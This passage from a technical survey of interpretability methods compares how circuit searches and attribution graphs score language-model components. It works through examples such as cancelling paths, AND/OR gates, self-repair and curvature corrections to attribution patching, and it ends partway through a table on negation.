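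ACDC should do better here, because KL divergence counts any departure from the model's predictions, whichever answer gains from it. But it also has trouble finding the "negative" heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, which push against the correct name. Conmy and colleagues found none of them in the nine-head circuit, which used a threshold of 0.0575. They appeared at 0.00398, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included many heads Wang and colleagues had not listed. When the search used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it found no negative heads at any threshold.

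Taking the absolute value of the change isn't an easy fix. Conmy and colleagues tried keeping every edge whose removal changes the measure by at least τ in either direction. On the Mary-and-John task, this recovered the known circuit less well than using either KL divergence or the logit difference.

### Thresholds and order

The threshold τ largely determines the size of the circuit, and the method does not identify the right value. In one of Conmy and colleagues' tasks, a small model predicts variable names in code documentation. The model's graph has 1,377 edges. ACDC kept 34 of them at τ = 0.095 and 258 at τ = 0.005, and the circuit's divergence from the model was 1.2 at the higher threshold and 0.33 at the lower one. One head that earlier researchers had described as playing a supporting role appeared only in the larger circuit.

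The order of the tests matters as well. If a node is active when either of two inputs is active, removing one input changes nothing while the other remains. ACDC therefore drops the first input it tests and keeps the second, which the node now depends on. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer and also found that order affected their results on induction.

Larger models show a similar instability. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a copying task with tokens of different frequencies and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits differed in their edges, and small differences in the input could change which redundant edges the search kept. Yet edges that seemed specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In models larger than Pythia-70M, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. They recommend running the search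 several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. A single ACDC circuit may omit an edge that the model uses because another edge could do the same work.

### What newer searches do instead

Many recent methods score every edge in the intact model before selecting any, so no edge loses credit because of an earlier decision. A common scoring method is EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of patching an edge from gradients at several points between the original and counterfactual inputs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) then selects the edges with the largest *absolute* scores, so the circuit also includes edges that harm performance.

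However, the selection step can bring the old restriction back. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the usual greedy procedure, which starts at the output and adds high-scoring edges into nodes it has already selected. Limited to four edges in the example above, it takes M2's edge to the output (0.7), v's edge into M2 (0.4), w's edge into M2 (0.3) and finally M1's edge to the output (0.2). It never reaches v's edge into M1, although that edge scores 0.6.

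Nikankin and colleagues replaced this procedure with an integer program that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In the example, that set consists of both edges from v and both edges to the output. With w set to zero, this circuit outputs 1.0, close to the model's 0.9, whereas the greedy circuit outputs 0.7.

On real models, the gain was small. In the validation results for six combinations of model and task, the integer program alone brought the circuit closer to the model's behaviour in three and moved it further away in three. Early experiments had shown that the program was much better at maximising the total score, so Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the problem is in the edge scores. On these tasks at least, errors in the scores seem to matter more than the limits of backward selection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes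 the scores instead, by replacing the ordinary gradient in EAP and EAP-IG with a modified one.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, 9.1% of edges had positive scores on some samples of the data and negative scores on others. One of their remedies removes edges whose sign is unstable. Another reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges and fills the rest by absolute score, so the circuit can include inhibitory edges without crowding out the others. The best share differed between models and tasks.

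Other methods select whole paths. An early version, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), extends paths backward one step at a time and keeps only the N strongest at each step, so it can still discard a path before reaching its strongest contribution. *MINAR* (2026), a method for networks that learn to execute algorithms, ranks the edges, then builds the circuit from complete input-to-output paths that include the top-ranked edges. A strong edge can then bring a weak downstream edge into the circuit. In the example, v's edge into M1 would bring in M1's edge to the output.

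*Complete Path Contribution* finds the k strongest paths in the whole network, regardless of the net scores of the nodes along them. Its search keeps a list of partial paths, each with an upper limit on how strong any completion could be, and always extends the one with the highest limit. When a finished path reaches the top of the list, no remaining path can be stronger. In the example, the first result would be the path from v through M1, which Hierarchical Attribution cuts first. On a laptop, the search handled a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths, but the network was a plain multilayer perceptron, far simpler than a language model.

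A search can also avoid making decisions in a fixed order. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns a mask over all nodes together, at scales from whole blocks to single neurons. Barez and colleagues note that learned masks usually give sparser circuits, but that the results depend on chance and on training settings such as the learning rate. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks every attention head and MLP matrix using gradients on paraphrases of the same prompt, with no counterfactual input or backward search. Across twelve tasks on two small models, this method performed about as well as the EAP family or better. However, its scores are also partly inherited. Each unit's score is its share of the activity in its layer's attention or MLP block, multiplied by how consistent the whole block's gradients are, so a head can rank higher because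 of the other heads in its layer.

Some methods keep the greedy search and try to make it more stable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) repeats the pass over all components until removing any single one would break the circuit, although it might still be possible to remove two together. *LAWFUL* (2026) prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. It also builds each larger circuit by adding to the previous one, so a component can't appear at one setting and disappear at the next, as w did.

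ACDC still does well at what it was designed to do, which is find a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) compared it with a search policy trained by reinforcement learning and with greedy selection from EAP-IG scores. ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit on nine of ten behaviours. On the tenth, matching countries with their capitals, no threshold reached the target faithfulness of 0.9, and the best result was 0.72.

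## How do attribution graphs pass influence backwards?

The searches described so far mostly rank nodes by signed scores, so a node can get a low score when its routes to the output cancel. *Circuit tracing*, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced, builds an *attribution graph* of the latents active on one prompt and passes influence backward from the output along every edge. It ignores signs when it ranks nodes, so a node can get a high score even when the effects of its routes add up to zero.

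### Rewriting the model for one prompt

The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Unlike the latents of an ordinary transcoder, which predict the output of a single MLP, its latents read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

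where a^ℓ′ holds the activations of the latents at layer ℓ′ and W^(ℓ′→ℓ) their decoder directions for layer ℓ. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. With this transcoder in place of the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had restricted these to prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

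Matching the original model's output half the time is not enough to explain a particular output, so they build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They add back, as constants, whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, as Ge and colleagues do, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two models work the same way inside, since the constants would guarantee it however poor the transcoder was.

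The attribution graph has nodes for the active latents, the prompt's tokens and the candidate output tokens, plus *error nodes* that hold the added constants. Each edge is the source's activation times the connecting weight, as in Ge and colleagues' graph, so it can be positive or negative. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, and explain that one backward pass from a target gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. These effects are exact only while the attention patterns and scaling factors are held fixed.

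### From edges to influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it as follows:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
3. Define the strength of a path as the product of its edges, and add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes.
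4. Average each node's total over the candidate output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This is the node's *influence score*.
5. Rank the nodes and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of all influence.
6. Score each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keep the edges that account for 98% of the total.

For step 3, A² covers all paths with two edges, A³ all paths with three, and so on, so the sum is

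$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because edges run only from earlier to later nodes.

A node inherits its influence score from the nodes it feeds into, because each node passes its whole score back to its inputs in proportion to the size of their edges. Unlike Hierarchical Attribution, this method scores the whole graph before dropping anything, and it can keep nodes that push the output down. For long prompts, though, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph greedily from the most influential nodes found so far, which brings back some of the problems of backward search.

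Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. How much remains depends heavily on the thresholds. For one acronym prompt, the graph had 236 nodes at a node threshold of 95%, 55 at the default of 80% and 27 at 70%. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary, but others have adopted it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses 80% and 98%, after limiting the graph to the 7,500 most influential latents. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses the same two values for models that generate images.

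### When the routes cancel

Suppose an output receives +4 from p, −4 from q and +2 from r, so its net input is 2. A fourth node, s, is the only input to p and q, and activates both. Neither s nor r has any inputs.

The absolute values add up to 10, so the normalised edges to the output are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Since s is the only input of p and q, it inherits the full influence of both. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to absolute values, so the table covers both methods.

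| Node | Edge to output | Influence | Influence, negative edges set to 0 | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | +4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| q | −4 | 0.4 | 0 | −4 |
| r | +2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| s | none | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0 |

Node s has the highest influence but makes no net contribution to the output. Removing s turns off both p and q, and the output stays at 2. Removing r reduces the output to 0, yet r has the lowest influence in the usual version.

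Pruning makes this worse. The four scores add up to 1.8, of which s accounts for 44% and p and q for 22% each. The published pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at most 80%, so it keeps s and either p or q, and drops r. If p comes first, the pruned graph contains a strong positive route from s to the output but omits the route that cancels it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* instead takes the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%, which would keep s, p and q. That graph includes the negative edge but still omits r, which supplies the entire net output.

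Giving s a high score is still defensible, because s drives two real mechanisms that cancel on this prompt but may not on another. If something else turned q off, the output would be 6, and s would be responsible for 4 of it. A ranking by net contribution would drop s and leave p and q with no visible cause. The influence score is a reasonable measure of how much activity passes from s to the output, and is wrong only when read as a measure of how much the output depends on s.

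How much this matters depends on how often contributions cancel in real models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured this cancellation among individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels. Across 18 language models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, it took 53 components to reach 90% of the net contribution and 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of the absolute contributions.

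Absolute values also did worse at identifying what a prediction depends on. When Oskin removed the four components with the largest net contributions, the predicted token's score fell by 3.6 times the average change in other tokens' scores. Removing the four with the largest absolute contributions gave a ratio of 2.0. Oskin argues for keeping signs when summing over paths too, because signed contributions along different paths add. Activation times gradient computes such a sum, and it gives s a score of 0.

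Oskin's results also weaken the argument that the cancelling routes are real mechanisms. A search for components that specifically suppressed a rival token found none, since the contributions against the rival looked like those against any other token. But these results are for neurons and channels, and cancellation may be less common among latents. Some opposing parts are clearly real, such as the negative heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball latents likewise have negative edges to "football".

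Signs also matter when nodes are merged. Mazur and colleagues merge all the image positions where a latent is active into one node, and add up the signed contributions before taking absolute values. A latent that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another therefore scores 0, whereas it would score 6 if they took absolute values first. They acknowledge that merging can hide such cancellations.

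### Do influence scores predict measured effects?

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence scores on 20 prompts by ablating every latent in turn and measuring how far the model's output probabilities moved. Influence predicted these changes best, followed by the direct edge from the latent to the output, then the size of the latent's activation. Indirect routes therefore help predict a latent's importance, even with the signs removed.

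They also checked influence between pairs of latents, by ablating one latent and recording the change in those downstream. The rank correlation between influence and measured effect averaged 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, relatively few pairs combined a large influence with no effect. If the output were another latent, it and s would form such a pair, so total cancellation seems uncommon between latents, at least on those prompts.

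The correlation is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The test uses the absolute value of each measured effect, so it can't show whether one latent raises or lowers another. It also keeps attention fixed during the ablation. Under that condition, as the paper points out, direct effects are nearly certain to agree with the graph, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. A more informative test is whether the graph predicts later effects. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, so the useful check is whether the graph correctly predicts the change in C.

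Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test in an image generator without holding its attention fixed. They took the 30 most influential latents in each of 86 graphs, ablated them one at a time, and measured the effect on the other 29. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explained a latent in the image part of the model and 0.55 for the text part. High influence scores were more reliable than the ordering of the rest, since pairs with low or moderate influence could differ in effect by a factor of ten or more at the same predicted value.

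Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change in both and compared how the activations shifted at later layers. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The shifts differed more with each further layer, and their sizes diverged more than their directions. A route that spans a few layers is therefore better supported than one through most of the network, although influence scores multiply edges along both in the same way.

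### Missing latents and merged layers

Error nodes have no inputs, so influence that reaches one goes no further. If the transcoder has no latent for some step in the model's computation, the effect of that step shows up as error, and nothing upstream gets credit for what it contributed through that step. Ameisen and colleagues call this *chain-breaking*.

Two measures track how much influence is lost to error nodes. *Completeness* is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that reaches the prompt's tokens. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Losses compound along a path, so if each node gets a fifth of its input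 from errors, 64% of the influence survives two steps and 41% survives four.

These losses can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with scrambled spelling. The model refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal to anything in the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. More recent transcoders lose less on ordinary text. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on two small models.

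The graph includes only active latents, so it also omits any that another latent has silenced. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, latents for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" latents. When this suppression succeeds, the graph leaves it out, even though the model might have declined to answer without it.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter chains of latents, so fewer chains break. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, each amplifying the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them with latents in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. The resulting graph is easier to read, and a single missing latent can no longer cut off everything before it.

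But the cross-layer graph also hides a loop that the model may use. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other through the later layers. If the model does use this loop, the early Copenhagen latents in the cross-layer graph inherit credit that belongs partly to later steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose true computation is known. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a circuit with several successive steps as a sum of single-step circuits. The output is the same, but the explanation omits intermediate parts that the model used.

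### What frozen attention leaves out

The method fixes the attention patterns, so it takes as given which tokens attend to which. The graph can trace what an attention head copies from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. It therefore includes influence through the head's values but not through its queries and keys.

Ameisen and colleagues show what this omits with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, latents for the earlier "Sally" feed "say Sally" latents and the output. The model probably found this word by induction, matching the second "Aunt" to the first. That match happens in the queries and keys, so the graph gives "Aunt" no credit for it. The graph shows only that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

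The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active on the text after "(B)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further experiments found three crucial latents that are active on correct answers. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention.

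Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so low influence is weak evidence that a word doesn't matter. The accompanying ablation tests can't correct for this because they also hold attention fixed. Path patching, however, can test queries and keys directly.

Explaining attention is harder because the match between a query and a key is a product. Credit for it belongs to pairs of latents, one at each token, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) showed how to explain attention patterns through the interactions between paired latents and add the results to attribution graphs. This method is not yet standard, and Draye and colleagues still freeze attention and list attention attribution as a next step.

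### Passing influence through generated text

The same calculation works when the nodes are pieces of text. Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input for the next, so a sentence in the prompt can affect the final answer indirectly, through the model's intermediate reasoning. Many methods for scoring prompts count only each sentence's direct effect on the answer.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a correction called CAGE. It starts from any existing method that scores how much each generated sentence depends on every sentence before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each generated sentence's scores by their sum. With A for the resulting matrix, the total influence is

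$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

This is the same matrix as B, written differently. To explain several generated sentences together, one adds their rows.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning and then the answer. The reasoning depends 90% on the first prompt sentence and 10% on the second. The answer depends 70% on the reasoning and 30% on the second prompt sentence. If we count only direct effects on the answer, the first prompt sentence gets 0 and the second gets 0.3. CAGE gives the first 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the second 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

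CAGE's scores for the prompt's sentences always add up to 1 for each generated sentence, because the graph has no error nodes and all influence ends at the prompt. Even if the model answers mostly from what it learned in training, CAGE still divides all the credit among the prompt's sentences.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured *attribution coverage*, the fraction of the original sentences whose score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. The measure favours even scores, but the sentences of a problem need not matter equally.

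Their other test doesn't have this weakness. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. It fell faster with CAGE's order in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, with average gains of 11 to 16%. This is good evidence that passing credit through the intermediate text finds prompt sentences that direct scoring ranks too low.

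The evidence for dropping negative scores is weaker. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores flip sign as they pass through the graph and wipe out the influence of important sentences, while scores without normalisation grow out of control. They compared three versions of CAGE on 100 multi-step reasoning questions. The results below are for underlying scores that came from deleting sentences. RISE is the area under the curve of falling probability, and MAS is a variant that also accounts for the size of the scores. Lower is better for both.

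| Version of CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, RISE | Qwen 3 8B, MAS | Qwen 3 14B, RISE | Qwen 3 14B, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative scores, normalised | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.179 |
| No negative scores, not normalised | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.205 |
| Negative scores kept, not normalised | 0.214 | 0.332 | 0.180 | 0.254 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the benefit. Once it is removed, keeping negative scores changes little more in three of the four columns but clearly worsens results in the last. Walker and Ewetz did not test a version that keeps negative scores and normalises them.

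The example with p, q, r and s suggests why such a version is difficult. Dividing the signed edges by their net total of 2 gives p a score of 2, q −2, r 1 and s 0, which correctly identifies r as the source of the output. But if r supplied 0.1 instead of 2, p and q would score 40 and −40, and a 1% error in either score would be 0.4. If r supplied nothing, the net total would be 0 and the scores would be undefined.

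## What if parts work jointly or replace one another?

So far, we have judged a part's inherited score by comparing it with the measured effect of changing that part. This works when parts contribute separately. But when parts work jointly, or when one can replace another, the effect of changing a single part can overstate its contribution or miss it entirely.

### Two parts and one unit

Suppose two active parts, A and B, feed a unit that adds 1 to the output. The unit might need both parts (an AND gate), need only one of them (an OR gate), or add 0.5 for each. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the AND and OR cases to show that removing parts from a normal run can give the opposite results from restoring them to a corrupted run (here, one with both parts off).

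| | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A or B alone | 1 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| Sum of the two removal effects | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore A or B alone | 0 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| Equal share of the unit's score | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

A removal effect of 0 shows only that the output doesn't need the part while everything else is intact. In the OR case, ablating parts one at a time would discard both A and B, even though the output depends on the pair. Letting each inherit an equal share of the unit's importance would keep both, but equal shares can't distinguish the three gates.

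Some inherited scores miss the OR gate too. One can write it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the two parts. When both parts are 1, x is 2 and the function is flat there, so its gradient is 0 and activation times gradient gives both parts a score of 0. Relevance propagation gives each part 0.5.

### Finding the gates in a real model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, identify gates in GPT-2 Small by running the same search twice, once removing edges and once restoring them. Edges found only by removing count as AND edges, those found only by restoring count as OR edges, and those found both ways count as additive. They use three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, the earlier task about the years of a war, and pronoun agreement, where "themselves" should follow "Many girls insulted".

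To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component on the Mary-and-John task. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage. Removing two additive edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The labels depend on the two circuits being about the same size. If the removal search keeps many more edges, some additive edges will appear only in its circuit and be mislabeled as AND edges.

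Most circuit searches only remove edges. Chen and colleagues work out what each type of search should miss and confirm it on toy gates. A gradient-based method such as EAP finds neither edge of a two-input OR gate. ACDC and learned masks each find only one of the two, and with learned masks, which one depends on the mask's starting values. Chen and colleagues don't count how many edges these searches miss in GPT-2 Small.

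A faithfulness test is unlikely to reveal the missing edge, because one edge is enough to keep an OR gate working. Chen and colleagues therefore also deleted each circuit from the model and measured how much the model's performance fell. Deleting circuits from a search that combined removing and restoring lowered performance more than deleting removal-only circuits of the same size. This difference is consistent with standard circuits leaving working alternatives behind in the model. It was largest for EAP.

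ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive edges, while learned masks found far more additive ones, so the proportions partly reflect the search method. Which heads each gate combines is more informative than these proportions. In the Mary-and-John circuit, OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, and AND gates combined heads with different functions.

Individual heads can show these patterns strongly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that restoring one Name Mover head to a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing the same head from a normal run lowers it by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect when restored alone but a clear effect when removed. A ranking based only on restoring heads, or only on removing them, will therefore miss important ones.

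### Self-repair

In *self-repair*, later components compensate for an ablation, so the measured effect is smaller than what the ablated part contributed. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, the backup Name Movers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study of the Hydra effect, which found that backups make up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a part that contributes 1 would have a measured effect of about 0.3.

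*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much other heads compensate when the three Name Movers are removed. Removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the Name Movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by the increase. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the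 intact model, so no score based only on those three quantities can distinguish them.

Not every head labelled a backup takes over in this way. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* finds one whose effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers are removed. Three others behave much like Name Movers but have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present, so a head can do the same job as another without being its replacement.

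The amount of repair also seems to depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the heads that retrieve the correct name in the Mary-and-John task. They split the direct contribution lost through ablation, D, into the harm that reaches the output, H, and three kinds of repair:

$$D = H + R + B + N$$

R is released suppression. Some heads normally push against the name the model is about to predict, and they push less when the signal for that name weakens. B is the net change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute, and N comes from rescaling the residual stream just before the output. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 of repair, of which 0.32 was released suppression and 0.51 came from other components.

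They then compared six Pythia models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 from the logit difference. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the logit difference recovered to about 0.05 above its normal value. In the largest, with 12 billion, it remained about 0.38 below normal. One reason is that the opposing heads normally subtract about 1.1 in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so reducing this suppression can recover less in the large model. On this task at least, a small ablation effect is weaker evidence that a part is unimportant in a small model than in a large one.

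The term "self-repair" suggests that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units were already opposing the signal in the intact model. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true or false, and found that one or two central neurons carry about half of the total effect. They varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later unit r roughly followed a straight line:

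$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If own is 1 and the slope γ is −2, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. The unit would seem to have been recruited by the ablation, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 units that the central neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. If a unit had switched on only after serious damage, its contributions would not have fallen on a straight line.

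This account fits the released suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured. Gong and colleagues' backups weren't completely dormant either, since they contributed 0.57 before the ablation. But most of the evidence comes from a single task and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same rule. Whichever account is right, an ablation's measured effect combines the loss of the part with the response of everything downstream.

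### Redundant latents

Redundancy also affects dictionaries. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, looked for the cross-layer transcoder latents that matter most on a given prompt. When they patched latents one at a time, an average of only about 185 in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect, though thousands were active. They attribute this to redundancy and compensation among latents. Numerical precision may also contribute, because a tiny effect can round to zero.

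Single-latent patching can't rank most latents because so many tie at zero. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model's output on the Mary-and-John task when only the 50 or 200 top-ranked latents remained. Lower values are better because they mean the output stayed closer to the original.

| Ranking method | Llama, 50 | Llama, 200 | Gemma, 50 | Gemma, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one latent at a time | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
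| Gradient estimate | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Gradient estimate with synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Going from 50 to 200 latents helped a lot with the gradient ranking but barely with the patching ranking. At 200 latents, the gradient ranking therefore worked better, even though gradients are supposed to approximate the effects that patching measures.

The last row adds a score for *synergy*, which is how much more two latents recover together than they do separately:

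$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

where M is the amount of the original behaviour that the latents recover. In the two-part example, synergy is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for addition. The method takes latents near the cutoff, tests each with eight latents that have already qualified, and raises its score if the median synergy is positive. It ignores negative synergy, so it can rescue latents that work jointly, but it gives no extra credit to latents that replace one another.

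With 50 latents, synergy brought the output about as close to the original as the plain gradient estimate did with 75, but this advantage was gone by 200 latents. With 50 latents on Gemma, patching one latent at a time did as well as synergy, so the practical gain is modest.

One of the rescued latents in Llama responds to words that start with J. It had positive synergy (0.156) with a later latent for given names, which suggests that the model uses the first letter as evidence that a word is a name. Its synergy with a latent for "Jacob" was −0.375, probably because both carry much of the same information about that word.

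### When the estimate itself is wrong

Gradient estimates have a separate problem. Attribution patching, the version that uses a counterfactual input, assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the resulting error to curvature, meaning that the rate itself changes along the way. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

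$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here M is the output score, δ is the change in activation, and H is the matrix of M's second derivatives with respect to the activation. In the earlier path-patching example, the output depends on x₃ as (2x₃ + 1)² + 3, and changing x₃ from 1 to 0 lowers it by 8. The gradient at 1 is 12, so the first-order estimate is a drop of 12. The second derivative is 8, so the correction adds back 4, which gives the exact drop of 8 because the function is quadratic.

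The relevant curvature is that of the whole network downstream of the part. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the part's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%. The correct term requires only one more backward pass, because one can calculate Hδ without constructing H. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into several steps and correct the estimate at each one.

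They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | First-order | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

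The correction worked very well on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 and Llama, but it hardly helped with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Better estimates can also change which parts are included in a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the first-order estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

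The larger the correction is relative to the first-order estimate, the less reliable the score is likely to be. In the example, this ratio is 4/12, or about 0.33. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also learn the errors from a few exact measurements. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the researchers measure a sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the remaining estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17 to 26% less error than using the same computation to measure the components with the largest estimates. Each component's error also tends to be similar across prompts for the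 same task. Corrections learned from some factual-recall prompts reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects on other prompts by 75 to 79%. Errors in factual recall may therefore be fairly predictable even where the second-order term does little to remove them.

Neither correction would help find the parts of an OR gate. At x = 2, the gradient, the curvature, and the true effect of removing either part alone are all zero, so there is no error to correct. Finding the pair requires removing both parts together or restoring one of them in a corrupted run.

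## Does an important phrase make its words important?

The words of a phrase often work jointly, and negation is a simple case. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a text by computing (1 − 2n) × g, where n is 1 if the text contains "not" and g is 2 if it contains "good". Both are otherwise 0. The model then outputs 2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for "not good". The phrase clearly matters, but the scores of its words depend on the method:

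| Method | not | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
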